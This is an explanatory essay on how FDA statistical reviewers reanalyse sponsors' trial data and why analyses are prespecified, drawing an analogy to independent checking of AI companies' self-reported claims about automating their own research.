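# Independent statistical review in drug regulation as a model for checking AI research

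## What do a drug regulator's statisticians do, and why compare their work with checking AI research?

Statistical reviewers are statisticians at a drug regulator who examine a company's evidence for a new medicine. In the United States they work for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether a drug may be sold. The company applying for approval, called the *sponsor*, runs the trials, analyses the results and writes the case for its own drug. The reviewers get the data for each patient, rerun the sponsor's analyses, and tell their superiors whether the data support the sponsor's claim.

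AI companies are now in a position similar to a drug sponsor's. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the largest, use AI systems to do a growing share of their AI research, and most of what the public knows about the results comes from the companies themselves. It is an open question whether the FDA's way of checking an interested party's evidence would work for this research.

### The law of 1962

Before 1962, a sponsor had to show the FDA that a drug was safe, but not that it worked. Under the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, the sponsor filed an application and could start selling the drug if the agency did not object within 60 days.

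Senator Estes Kefauver of Tennessee had held hearings on the drug industry since 1959. He was mainly concerned about prices, but some physicians who testified also complained that companies sold drugs on very weak evidence. His bill was in trouble by the summer of 1962, when American newspapers reported that thousands of children abroad had malformed limbs after doctors prescribed the sedative thalidomide to their mothers during pregnancy. American pharmacies never sold the drug, because Frances Kelsey, the FDA medical officer in charge of the application, kept telling the sponsor that its data were inadequate. Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments that October.

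The part of the law that changed drug research most was about effectiveness, even though thalidomide was a failure of safety. It required a sponsor to supply "substantial evidence" that its drug did what the label claimed, which Congress defined as evidence from "adequate and well-controlled investigations" by qualified experts. The FDA also had to approve the drug before it could be sold. For decades the agency took the plural "investigations" to mean at least two trials, but in 1997 Congress allowed it to accept one, with supporting evidence.

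Benamouzig and Carpenter, in *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, call the resulting system "approval regulation", which combines a required minimum of experiments with the state's power of veto. A sponsor earns nothing from a new drug until the regulator authorises it. Benamouzig and Carpenter attribute a worldwide system of experiments to this fact. Sponsors hand over their data for the same reason.

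### How a drug claim reaches the FDA

A sponsor usually tests a drug in people in three phases. In phase 1, the sponsor gives it to a few dozen volunteers, often healthy ones, to find out what dose the body tolerates. In phase 2, up to a few hundred patients take it, and the sponsor looks for signs that it works and settles on a dose. Phase 3 trials enrol hundreds or thousands of patients, and most are *confirmatory trials*, which the sponsor designs to test one stated claim. The sponsor may search for promising patterns in phase 2 because a later trial will show whether they hold.

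Random assignment and blinding make a confirmatory trial credible. Random assignment means chance determines which patients get the drug and which get the comparison treatment, often a placebo. If doctors chose, they might give the new drug to their healthier patients, which would make it look more effective than it is. Blinding keeps patients and doctors from knowing which treatment each patient got. It matters much more when the outcome is a pain rating than when it is death.

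Suppose a sponsor gives a new antidepressant to 100 patients and a placebo to another 100. It decides in advance to judge the trial on one outcome, called the *primary endpoint*, which here is the share of patients who have recovered after eight weeks. In the drug group 59 patients recover, compared with 45 in the placebo group. A useless drug would sometimes produce such a gap too, because chance might have put more of the patients who were going to recover anyway into the drug group. The *p-value* is the probability of a gap at least this large, in either direction, if the drug did nothing. A standard chi-squared test gives a p-value of 0.048, a little under one in twenty.

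By convention, a p-value below 0.05 counts as a positive result. A sponsor that uses this threshold accepts a *false positive rate*, or type I error rate, of 5 percent. Of a hundred trials of useless drugs, about five would have p-values below 0.05, and in half of those the drug would look worse than the placebo. People often misread the p-value as the probability that the particular drug is useless. That probability also depends on how many of the drugs that reach such a trial actually work.

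The imaginary result depends on which version of the test the sponsor uses. Another textbook version, which corrects for the fact that patients come in whole numbers, gives 0.066, which is above the 5 percent threshold, so the trial would fail. Testing many outcomes creates another problem. If a sponsor tested ten unrelated outcomes at the 5 percent level, a drug that did nothing would have about a 40 percent chance of producing at least one false positive. Statisticians call this problem *multiplicity*. So before anyone sees results by treatment group, the sponsor writes a *statistical analysis plan*, which fixes the test to run and the patients to count. Choices fixed in writing before the results could influence them are *prespecified*, and choices made after seeing results are *post hoc*.

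### Inside the review

After the trials, the sponsor sends the FDA a New Drug Application, or a Biologics License Application if the product is something like a vaccine or an antibody. The agency takes 60 days to decide whether the application is complete enough to review. If the drug has a new active ingredient, the agency then aims to decide within ten months whether to approve it, or within six months if it has priority status. These deadlines go back to the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, under which sponsors pay fees and the FDA commits to a timetable.

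Several specialists review an application at once. *Reviews Complete and Acceptable?*, an FDA page that a library archived in 2009, describes how they work together. A medical reviewer may recalculate the results for a group of patients that the sponsor never analysed separately, or disagree about which patients belong in the analysis. If the results differ from the sponsor's, the medical reviewer asks the statistical reviewer for a fresh analysis. The pharmacology reviewer, who reads the animal studies, also consults the statistician, for instance to judge whether tumours in long-term tests are due to more than chance.

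Jay Siegel, then the head of an FDA review office, said at a workshop recorded in the Institute of Medicine's *FDA Regulatory Review* (1999) that clinical and statistical reviewers frequently spent half or more of their time on an application assessing the validity of its data. They checked whether the sponsor had followed its own protocol on randomisation and blinding, compared results between hospitals, and gave primary endpoints more attention than secondary ones. Siegel thought false positives were far more likely in trials meant to show that a new drug is equivalent to an old one. This is presumably because careless measurement hides real differences between the drugs, making them look equivalent.

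FDA inspectors also visit trial sites and compare the sponsor's data with the original patient records. At the same workshop David Lepay, who ran the inspections, reported that inspectors had found major violations in 3.3 percent of the 302 domestic visits in 1997, and at least something to correct in more than half. He also described six recent cases of serious misconduct by doctors running trials, one of whom had worked on 91 applications for 47 sponsors. None of the sponsors had reported any of the six to the FDA, although adequate monitoring should have caught most of the violations. These figures are almost thirty years old and are little guide to trials today, but they show why a regulator would want to check the data itself.

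At the end of the review, each reviewer writes an evaluation with a recommendation, and the director of the division or office decides. The statistical reviewer can therefore advise against an approval but cannot block it. In recent years the FDA has been merging the reviewers' evaluations into one document. It has promised to include any dissents from the decision, according to its summary of an October 2020 workshop. Outsiders at the workshop objected that a reviewer's doubts can fall short of a formal dissent and so go unrecorded. The sponsor receives either an approval or a "complete response letter", which lists what is missing.

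### How far AI research has become automated

A *research agent* is an AI system that plans, codes, runs and reports experiments with little human help. *Automated AI research* is research on AI systems in which research agents do most of the work. The *developer* is the company or laboratory behind the agents, the counterpart of the sponsor in drug regulation. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic claims to have automated all of its research, but both have published figures on their progress, nearly all of them self-reported.

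The best-known figure is Anthropic's report that its Claude models "lead" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development (Campbell, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, 17 September 2026). Anthropic says the share was under 1 percent in February. Humans still supervise the work that Claude "leads", and none of it counted as fully autonomous (EconoTimes, *Claude Rated “Lead” for 26% of Anthropic R&D Work; None Fully Autonomous*, 2026). Anthropic acknowledged that it used its own models to make the ratings.

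Anthropic's other numbers measure activity. *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude's share of the company's new code was more than 80 percent as of May 2026. According to company figures in Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, agents' working hours overtook those of human staff in March, and agents spend around 80 percent of their session time waiting for a person to respond. Human attention therefore seems to be the scarcer resource.

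OpenAI announced on 6 September that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company based this claim on its own measurements. By mid-August, its research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. People still set the priorities, and over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention.

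OpenAI published newer estimates on 18 November in its *Research acceleration* update. The share of two-to-four-hour tasks that agents complete on their own rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October, and the share of four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13 to 35 percent. Agents succeeded at 79 percent of jobs monitoring training runs, but at 25 percent of jobs writing code for the systems that serve models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* noted that seemingly finished work can still contain mistakes that take a person considerable effort to correct. Ideas still come mostly from people, though less uniformly than before. OpenAI's pretraining researchers credited humans with every central idea they named for GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released on the day of the update, they described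 developing ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026).

A statistical reviewer would question these success rates. OpenAI conceded, as Infobae also reported, that part of the rise may come from changes in which tasks researchers choose to delegate. Random assignment is meant to rule out that explanation, but nobody assigned these tasks at random. In September, an AI classifier judged whether the agents had succeeded, and OpenAI left out the cases where the outcome was uncertain. It also counted a task as a success when a person had stepped in along the way, whereas the November headline is about work that agents did alone. OpenAI disclosed these choices, and each is defensible, but a reader cannot tell which ones OpenAI made before seeing the numbers.

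### An interested party and an outside judge

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has done the closest thing to an FDA review of such claims. In May, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's statements about automated research in a risk report and found that the evidence did not adequately support the conclusion. One problem was a staff survey with too few respondents and overly coarse questions.

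In a larger investigation in the autumn, METR spent 11 weeks with access to internal data and staff. It estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had been rising since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It attributed most of the speed-up to AI, while humans remained in control of the research, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. This is probably the best outside evidence on how much the agents contribute, but readers cannot check most of it. METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this makes METR's work harder for others to check. He defended the redactions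 in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details would show competitors how to go faster.

A developer and an outsider can also read the same evidence differently. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met a threshold in its safety policy, which concerns AI-assisted research doubling the pace of progress. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) points out that the company based this on what it expects of future models, not on what it has observed in current ones. The announcement was more a precaution than a boast, but a statistical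 reviewer would have no data to reanalyse.

In both fields, an interested party produces the evidence and an outsider must judge it. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public while METR did its work, so its interest was as clear as any drug sponsor's. But METR was in a much weaker position than the FDA, because it came by invitation and Anthropic decided what it could publish, whereas a sponsor that withholds its data from the FDA cannot sell its drug. Proposals to license AI models also borrow from drug law, but they concern whether a product may be sold, while checking research concerns whether a finding is true, which can matter long before anyone sells anything.

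The remaining questions are which of the statistical reviewers' practices would carry over to research that AI agents largely do by themselves, and which work only because drug trials are slow and few, with an outcome that everyone can define beforehand.

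## How do reviewers reanalyse a company's trial data?

A *reanalysis* is an analysis of the original data by someone other than the people who made the claim. FDA reviewers start by trying to reproduce the company's numbers. Then they change the assumptions behind them to see whether the conclusion holds.

### What the sponsor hands over

A sponsor submits the data from each trial in two forms. *Tabulation datasets* contain what the trial staff recorded, in separate tables for information such as patients' age and sex, laboratory results and side effects. *Analysis datasets* contain what the sponsor's statisticians derived from those records. A typical row gives one patient's treatment and outcome, and marks whether the main analysis includes that patient. Both follow standards from CDISC, a nonprofit that sets data formats for clinical research, so a reviewer new to a trial already knows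 where to find, for example, the date a patient stopped treatment. The FDA requires these formats in new drug applications for trials that began after 17 December 2016.

The sponsor must also explain its data by listing every variable, with the rule for deriving it, in a *definition file* and describing anything unusual in a guide for the reviewer. The FDA's technical criteria for rejecting a submission require both the tabulation and the analysis datasets to come with a definition file and a core table of patients. The agency also asks for the programs that produced the analysis datasets and the main results on effectiveness. Reviewers often read these programs to learn how the sponsor calculated something, and then write their own.

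The FDA's *Study Data Technical Conformance Guide* (2025) gives the detailed specifications. The guide is not legally binding, and a sponsor may propose another approach that satisfies the law. The FDA continues to revise the guide and updated it twice in 2025, according to its *CBER-CDER Data Standards Program Annual Assessment 2025* (2026).

The sponsor submits the trial protocol, its dated amendments and the statistical analysis plan along with the data, so the reviewer can compare what the sponsor did with what it said it would do. AI research agents leave a similar record in their run logs, but developers have no comparable duty to submit them.

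### From a table back to a patient

Suppose a sponsor reports that 102 of 170 patients responded to its drug. To check this, the reviewer opens the analysis dataset and counts the patients on the drug who have a marker for response. The definition file gives the rule for the marker, which might be that a patient's symptom score fell by at least half between the start of the trial and week eight. The reviewer can look up both scores for any patient in the tabulation datasets and calculate the fall by hand. An annotated copy of the form that trial staff filled in shows which box each score came from. Tracing a score further back requires the hospital's own records, which an inspector has to visit the site to see.

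The reviewer also reruns the sponsor's primary analysis on the whole dataset. If the results differ from the sponsor's, the data may contain an error or the sponsor may have left out a step. At the workshop that the Institute of Medicine recorded, an FDA manager said his informal survey had found that the agency's statisticians had no standard procedure for judging data quality. They explored the data, tried to match the sponsor's results and followed up on whatever looked wrong.

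In one application, the sponsor left out the results of analyses that the protocol called for. FDA staff ran the analyses themselves and got a statistically significant result that counted against the product. They also found that the summary figures in a key table did not come from the same analysis. The sponsor could not adequately explain either problem. Someone reading a journal article about this trial would probably have noticed nothing, because finding the missing results took both the protocol and the data.

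When the reviewer's numbers match the sponsor's, the reviewer has learned only that the sponsor calculated its results correctly. The sponsor could still have chosen a poor analysis.

### Changing the assumptions

A *sensitivity analysis* repeats an analysis under other defensible assumptions, such as which patients to include. Analyses usually include everyone assigned to a treatment, even those who stopped taking it, because random assignment makes the full groups comparable. A *per-protocol* analysis includes only the patients who followed the instructions, which can be misleading if, for example, the sickest patients on the drug stop taking it. A reviewer may also change the statistical model, perhaps by adjusting for how ill patients were at the start.

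Missing data are harder to handle, because the reviewer cannot look up what happened to a patient who stopped coming. Suppose the trial with 102 responders had 200 patients in each group, and 30 in each left before the final visit. Of the 170 who remained in the placebo group, 82 responded. The table shows how the p-value from a standard chi-squared test depends on what happened to the 60 missing patients.

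| Assumption about the missing patients | Responders on drug | Responders on placebo | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 102 of 170 | 82 of 170 | 0.030 |
| None of them responded | 102 of 200 | 82 of 200 | 0.045 |
| One responded, on placebo | 102 of 200 | 83 of 200 | 0.057 |
| All 30 on placebo responded, and none on the drug | 102 of 200 | 112 of 200 | 0.32, with placebo ahead |

Counting every missing patient as a failure sounds strict, and the trial still passes, but one extra responder on placebo pushes the p-value above 0.05. The scenario in the last row is far-fetched, and a sensible reviewer wouldn't reject a drug because of it, since hardly any trial with this many missing patients would pass that test.

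Reviewers learn more by asking how unfavourable the missing patients' results would have to be to change the conclusion, which is called a *tipping-point analysis*. In this example, the p-value stays below 0.05 if at least as many of the missing drug patients responded as of the missing placebo patients, and otherwise rises above it. One might expect that condition to hold if the drug works, but it could fail if the drug patients left because of side effects and became ill again, while some of the placebo patients left because they felt fine and saw no point in another visit. The missing placebo patients would then include more responders, and the trial would have succeeded only because they were not counted. The reviewer therefore looks at the recorded reasons for leaving, because equal numbers of missing patients in the two groups give little reassurance if the reasons differ.

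The table also treats each guess as an observed value, which makes the result look more certain than it is. In practice, statisticians often fill in each missing value many times, with random variation, and combine the results. These methods are still developing, and the FDA's *Publications from Office of Biostatistics Staff* includes a 2025 paper on a new tipping-point method.

### A drug for nausea in pregnancy

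In 2013 the FDA approved doxylamine-pyridoxine, a drug for nausea and vomiting in pregnancy, under the name Diclegis. The approval was based on one trial, in which the sponsor, Duchesnay, assigned 140 women to the drug and 140 to a placebo for two weeks. The primary endpoint was the change in a symptom score that runs from 3, meaning no symptoms, to 15. *Doxylamine-pyridoxine for nausea and vomiting of pregnancy randomized placebo controlled trial* (Persaud, Meaney and colleagues, 2018) reports a reanalysis of the data and describes what the FDA's reviewers had done.

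The sponsor's main analysis covered 131 women on the drug and 125 on placebo, but only 101 and 86 of them, respectively, provided a score on the last day. For the others, the sponsor used each woman's last available score, a method called *last observation carried forward*. With this method, women on the drug improved by 0.73 points more than women on placebo (p = 0.006).

Carrying scores forward favoured the drug in this trial. Nausea in pregnancy tends to fade by itself, and both groups improved a good deal over the two weeks. A woman who left early kept an early, worse score, as if she had stopped improving the day she left. More women left the placebo group, so it had more of these worse scores.

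The sponsor's analysis plan also called for a sensitivity analysis of only the women with complete data. In this analysis, Persaud and colleagues found that the drug's advantage shrank to 0.38 points, with a p-value of 0.107. The sponsor's own report gave a p-value of 0.18, and the FDA's statistical reviewer got 0.15. All three were above the 5 percent threshold. For the women who had also taken roughly the right number of tablets, the sponsor reported a p-value of 0.069, the FDA reviewer 0.044 and Persaud and colleagues 0.032. The three sets of analysts used the same data and nominally the same group of women, but their results fell on both sides of the threshold.

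The FDA then asked the sponsor for another analysis, using a model that included each woman's scores throughout the trial, including those of women who later left. The sponsor reported a p-value of 0.0002. Persaud and colleagues fitted four models that also used incomplete records and got p-values from 0.07 to 0.20. The results may differ because the sponsor's model apparently compared the groups over the whole two weeks, whereas the primary endpoint concerned the end of the trial, and the gap between the groups had narrowed after day 10.

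The drug may still have some effect. Leaving out women with incomplete data introduces its own bias. If women left the placebo group because they still felt sick, those who remained would be healthier on average than the whole group. Persaud and colleagues also planned their reanalysis after they knew the published results. Their stronger point is that the benefit was small. The sponsor planned the trial expecting a difference of 3 points, but even its most favourable estimate was less than a quarter of that.

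The FDA's statistical reviewer concluded that there was "some evidence" of effectiveness and left the clinicians to judge how important such a small effect was. In its summary, the agency acknowledged that the effect was small but noted that no other approved treatment existed. Health Canada reviewed the same trial in 2016 and called its results "not definitive". The reanalysis showed both regulators how much the results depended on the missing data, but they still had to decide what to do about it. No rule obliges the FDA to reject a drug because a sensitivity analysis fails.

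Persaud and colleagues got the trial data from Health Canada as tables in a PDF file, so they had to extract the numbers twice, by hand and with software, before analysing them. They also had to sign a confidentiality agreement, so they could not publish the data for others to check their work. When they asked the FDA for the data, it told them an answer might take several years.

### Odd sites and inspections

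A large trial may involve hundreds of hospitals, and a reviewer can compare them using the trial data alone. A hospital is suspicious if its patients have almost identical blood pressures, never report side effects, or do far better on the drug than patients anywhere else. None of these proves fraud, since a hospital with few patients in the trial can have unusual results by chance. The reviewer can remove the hospital's data from the analysis to see whether the overall result still holds, and can suggest inspecting the hospital.

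The FDA cannot inspect every trial site. In the late 1990s, inspecting an American site took about 70 hours, including preparation and writing up, according to an Institute of Medicine workshop report. The FDA tried to choose sites that had enrolled many patients or contributed most to the drug's apparent effect. For 37 new drugs that it approved in 1997, inspectors visited 180 American sites, between 2 and 13 for each application. Only three sites got the worst rating. At one of these, the doctor had enrolled clearly ineligible patients and broken the blinding halfway through the study, and some treatment records were dated before the staff member concerned had started working there.

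The same report describes a much larger audit. After approving a new use for a cancer drug, the FDA learned that one of the trial's 157 main sites had falsified data. The drug still looked effective without that site, but the agency wanted to know whether others had done the same. It calculated how much each site contributed to the result and found that the effect would remain statistically significant unless all of the 15 most influential sites were removed. It then inspected 41 sites, including all of the top four, two-thirds of the next 11, a smaller share of the rest, and any that had raised suspicion.

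At each site, inspectors went through every patient's records, but checked only 13 items that mattered for judging whether the drug worked. Nearly everything matched what the sponsor had submitted. Even when the FDA excluded every site with any discrepancy, the result stayed positive. The audit took place ten years after the events and used so many staff that the agency could not do the same for every application.

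Little in this method is specific to medicine. The auditors worked out which data the conclusion depended on, checked those most heavily, and sampled everything else so that no site could count on being ignored. Trials that measure how long a tumour takes to grow have had independent specialists reread every patient's scans. Citeline's *ODAC Backs Random Sample Audits Of Progression Events* reported that the FDA's cancer advisers favoured sampling here too, as long as the FDA could still demand a full audit when it saw a need.

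### The RECORD trial

Some of the most important data in a trial are judgements, such as whether a patient's chest pain was a heart attack. The reviewer's dataset contains only the final judgement, so rerunning the analysis will not reveal that it was wrong. Someone has to read the case records to find the error.

An FDA reviewer reanalysed RECORD, a trial of the diabetes drug rosiglitazone, which GlaxoSmithKline sold as Avandia. In 2007 the cardiologist Steven Nissen and the statistician Kathy Wolski had combined the results of dozens of trials and linked the drug to heart attacks. RECORD, with 4,447 patients, was the main evidence against that link. GlaxoSmithKline's investigators had found no overall increase in deaths or hospital stays from heart disease and strokes. But patients and doctors knew who was taking rosiglitazone. The committee that classified possible heart attacks and strokes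 was not supposed to know, but it depended on others to send it the cases.

Thomas Marciniak, a medical officer at the FDA, reviewed case records from the RECORD trial ahead of a public meeting of the agency's advisers in 2010. He found at least a dozen patients on rosiglitazone whose apparently serious heart problems were missing from the trial's count. He thought the errors tended to favour the drug and that the trial could not show it was safe. Later that year the FDA severely restricted the drug's use and required GlaxoSmithKline to arrange an independent *re-adjudication*, in which new experts classify the events again from the original records.

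The Duke Clinical Research Institute did the re-adjudication, with experts who did not know which drug each patient had taken. Duke compared the groups using a hazard ratio, which would be above 1 if patients on rosiglitazone had events at a higher rate than the other patients. For heart attacks, strokes and deaths from cardiovascular disease combined, the original ratio was 0.93 (95 percent confidence interval 0.74 to 1.15) and Duke's was 0.95 (0.78 to 1.17). The re-adjudication largely upheld the original result, and the FDA lifted most of the restrictions on the drug in November 2013.

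Marciniak was right to read the records, and the mistakes he found in individual cases deserved an answer. But to estimate how far off the result is, someone has to classify all the events again by the same rules, without knowing which treatment each patient got. A list of mistakes can't provide that estimate, even if they mostly favour one treatment. The FDA had strong reasons to ask for that reclassification before treating the original result as sound or worthless.

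Duke's experts could review only what had been recorded. If a doctor who knew that a patient was on rosiglitazone had failed to investigate a symptom, there might have been no record of it. Both confidence intervals also leave room for a modest increase in risk. But the re-adjudication established that misclassification by the original committee did not explain RECORD's reassuring result.

### The written review

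The statistical reviewer sets all this out in a document that others at the agency must be able to follow. Under the FDA's *Biostatistics New Drug Application Review Template* (2005), the reviewer lists the datasets and where they are stored, assesses their quality, describes the sponsor's methods and results, and explains any alternative methods the reviewer used. If the reviewer and the sponsor reach different conclusions, the reviewer must explain why. Another section covers whether the drug works differently by sex, race and age. A summary of at most ten pages must state the conclusion plainly enough for an educated reader who is not a statistician.

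The template lists problems that may affect a trial's results, including breaking the blind, unplanned looks at the results while the trial is running, a high dropout rate, a poor method for filling in missing values, and a change of primary endpoint partway through. The reviewer must also consider well-conducted trials in which the drug did not work, so a sponsor that ran four trials cannot present the two favourable ones as all the evidence.

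Under the FDA's template, the statistical reviewer may recommend further studies or label changes, but does not say whether the agency should approve the drug. A team leader or another senior statistician checks the review before it goes into the file.

### Japan and Europe

Japan's regulator, the Pharmaceuticals and Medical Devices Agency, began accepting patient-level data in the CDISC formats in October 2016 and has generally required them in new drug applications since April 2020. Its staff run their own analyses of the data. The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which evaluates drugs for the European Union, has traditionally received summaries of the results, or lists of individual patients' data in PDF files that are hard to analyse, as GMP News' *EMA Evaluates Access to Raw Data from Clinical Trials* explains. When European assessors want to test another assumption, they generally ask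 the company to run the analysis.

Assessors who don't have the data can still check a company's claims by asking it pointed questions, and a company that fabricated the answers would be taking a large risk. But assessors can only ask about problems they think of. A reviewer with the data may find a problem that nobody thought to ask about, as the FDA staff did when they found the missing analyses.

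In September 2022 EMA began a pilot in which companies could volunteer patient-level data with their applications. EMA's interim report, *Proof-of-concept pilot on using data from clinical studies in medicines evaluation*, covers the first five applications. Of the participants who answered a survey, 83 percent saw some benefit for assessing drugs and 93 percent saw a benefit for choosing which sites to inspect. They said that assessors could use the data to answer some questions themselves instead of asking the company, and that the data was most valuable when an application was complex or a drug's benefits and risks were hard to balance. Some national agencies that were not leading a review also ran their own analyses. The main obstacle was that the agencies needed more people skilled in statistical programming and biostatistics. In a presentation of the interim results, EMA concluded that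 assessors should not run such analyses routinely.

EMA's *Network Data Steering Group (NDSG)* (2026) called the pilot successful. EMA has extended it, but participation is still voluntary, and EMA had selected only thirteen applications by December 2025. The evidence for the pilot's success is fairly weak, because the survey measured what participants thought of the data, not whether the data led to better decisions, and companies with messy trials had little reason to volunteer. A stronger test would have two teams assess the same applications, one with the data and one without, and compare their findings.

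The European Commission wanted companies to submit raw trial data systematically when they first apply, and included this in its proposal for new medicines legislation. The resulting law enters into force on 23 December 2026, according to RAPS's *EU’s new pharmaceutical legislation to enter into force this month* (2026). EMA is aiming for routine submission in 2028, according to Pink Sheet's *EMA Eyes 2028 For US-Style Routine Submission Of Clinical Trial Raw Data*. By then its assessors will need enough programmers and statisticians to use the data.

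## Why must the outcome and the analysis be fixed in advance?

A reviewer with the trial data can rerun any analysis, but cannot tell from the data how many analyses the sponsor tried before choosing the one it reported. A p-value means little without that number. The FDA therefore wants the sponsor to choose its outcome and its analysis before anyone can know which choice would favour the drug.

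### How chance findings add up

Suppose a drug does nothing and the sponsor tests it on one outcome, with a threshold of 5 percent. The chance of correctly finding no effect is 0.95. If the sponsor also tests an unrelated outcome, the chance of finding nothing on either is 0.95 × 0.95. With *k* independent tests it is 0.95 multiplied by itself *k* times, so the chance of at least one false positive is

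1 − 0.95^*k*.

When there is no real effect, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5 percent significance level is 23 percent for five independent tests and 64 percent for twenty. The same arithmetic applies to a research agent that tries twenty variants of an experiment overnight.

*Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022), the FDA's guidance to sponsors on this problem, gives figures about half as large, 7 percent for three tests and 22 percent for ten. They are lower because the agency counts only false positives in the drug's favour, which have a 2.5 percent chance in each test. In a real trial the outcomes are usually related, for example because patients in less pain also tend to sleep better, so the true rate is somewhat lower than the formula gives.

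The number of tests grows quickly. A sponsor that measures four outcomes at three points in time, for two doses, has 24 chances of success, even without analyzing men and women separately. A sponsor that runs only one test still has a multiplicity problem if it picked the test after seeing the data, because different data would have led it to a different test. Nobody can count the tests that the sponsor might have run, so nobody can correct for them unless the sponsor lists its tests in advance, which makes *k* a known number.

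### Dividing up the 5 percent

A hypothetical painkiller could win FDA approval by showing an effect on any one of pain, sleep or walking distance. The sponsor lists the three outcomes in that order, and the trial gives p-values of 0.030, 0.012 and 0.040. All three are below 0.05, but a sponsor that counted any one result below 0.05 as a success would have a false positive rate of up to 14 percent if the outcomes were independent.

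The simplest remedy is the *Bonferroni* method, which divides the 5 percent equally among the tests. With three tests, each p-value must be below 0.0167, so the sponsor can claim only the effect on sleep. The method works no matter how closely the outcomes are related, because the chance of at least one false positive can't exceed the sum of the three separate chances, which is 5 percent.

*Holm's* method is less strict. The sponsor compares its smallest p-value with 0.0167, as before. If that test succeeds, two outcomes remain, so the next p-value must be below 0.05 ÷ 2, or 0.025. The p-value for pain is 0.030, which is above this threshold, so the testing stops. If it had been 0.020, pain would have passed, and so would walking distance, because the last test uses the full 0.05.

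The sponsor could instead commit to testing the outcomes in its listed order, each at the full 5 percent, and to stopping at the first failure. This *fixed-sequence* method allows all three claims here, and it still keeps the chance of making any false claim to at most 5 percent. The sponsor can make a false claim only if it passes the test for the first outcome on the list that the drug does not really affect, and the chance of passing that test is 5 percent.

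The drawback is that once one outcome fails, no later outcome can count. If the p-value for pain had been 0.060, the sponsor could have claimed nothing, despite the p-value of 0.012 for sleep. The FDA gives a more extreme example, in which the first outcome has a p-value of 0.59 and the second 0.001. The second result does not count, even though the Bonferroni method would have accepted it.

| Method | Pain (0.030) | Sleep (0.012) | Walking (0.040) |
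|---|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | No claim | Claim | No claim |
| Holm | No claim | Claim | Not tested |
| Hochberg | Claim | Claim | Claim |
| Fixed sequence | Claim | Claim | Claim |
| Fixed sequence, if pain had been 0.060 | No claim | Not tested | Not tested |

*Hochberg's* method uses the same thresholds as Holm's but starts from the largest p-value. If that is below 0.05, every outcome passes. Unlike Holm's method, it can produce too many false positives when outcomes are negatively correlated, so the sponsor has to justify using it.

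All of these methods are respectable, and the same data can support one claim or three depending on which method the sponsor chooses. A sponsor that could choose after seeing the results would pick whichever method gave it the most claims, and the 5 percent limit would no longer hold. The FDA mostly leaves the choice to the sponsor, as long as the sponsor makes it beforehand.

Some trials avoid extra false positives by requiring an effect on every main outcome, so there is only one way to succeed. For a migraine drug, the FDA may want to see an effect both on pain and on the patient's most bothersome other symptom, such as nausea. Requiring both makes an effective drug more likely to fail. If the trial has an 80 percent chance of detecting each effect and the two are independent, it has only a 64 percent chance of detecting both. Some people have suggested compensating by loosening the significance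 threshold to 6 or 7 percent for each outcome, but the FDA rejects this. The sponsor can enrol more patients instead.

A sponsor can also combine several events into a *composite endpoint*, such as the time until a patient first has a heart attack, has a stroke or dies. This needs only one test, but the result can mislead if the drug mainly prevents the least serious event. In RENAAL, a trial of the drug losartan in diabetic patients with kidney disease, the composite consisted of death, kidney failure or a doubling of a blood marker for kidney damage. The doubling made up 52 percent of patients' first events, and death made up 29 percent. The reviewer therefore examines each component, even though the sponsor doesn't have to correct for multiple testing when the breakdown only describes the result.

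### Looking at the results early

Sponsors often want to look at the results of a long trial before it ends. If the drug is clearly saving lives, it is hard to justify keeping half the patients on a placebo. But every look adds another chance of a false positive. Testing at the 5 percent level halfway through and again at the end raises the false positive rate to about 8 percent. With five equally spaced looks, the rate is about 14 percent. These rates are lower than they would be for independent tests, because each later look includes the patients from the earlier ones.

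Statisticians spread the allowed 5 percent risk of a false positive over the course of the trial. A sponsor planning two analyses of the data could use the same threshold of about 0.029 for both. Many sponsors prefer the *O'Brien-Fleming* approach, which sets the threshold at about 0.005 halfway through and 0.048 at the end. Stopping early then requires very strong evidence, while the threshold at the end is only slightly stricter than the usual 0.05.

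The sponsor can leave the exact date of each look open if it specifies a *spending function* in advance, which sets how much of the 5 percent it may have used by the time a given share of the planned data has arrived. If the halfway look is delayed until 60 percent of the data are in, the statistician uses the function to calculate the new threshold. But the sponsor may not move a look because of the results so far.

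Somebody has to see the results by treatment group to apply these rules. In most large trials, a committee of outside experts does this and tells the sponsor whether to continue, but not what the results were. If the sponsor knew that its drug was narrowly failing, it could adjust the rest of the trial in response. Whatever the threshold, trials that stop early overestimate the drug's benefit on average, because they tend to stop when the drug happens to be doing unusually well.

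### What the plan has to settle

The sponsor describes the main analysis in the trial protocol and works out the details in the statistical analysis plan. The FDA asks sponsors to specify every planned outcome, time point, dose, patient group and analysis before choosing a correction for multiplicity that fits them. The plan must also cover missing data, interim looks and any adjustment for how ill patients were at the start, and it must name the exact statistical test. In the imaginary antidepressant trial, a plan that specified only a "chi-squared test" would have let the sponsor choose between a version of the test under which the trial succeeded and one under which it failed.

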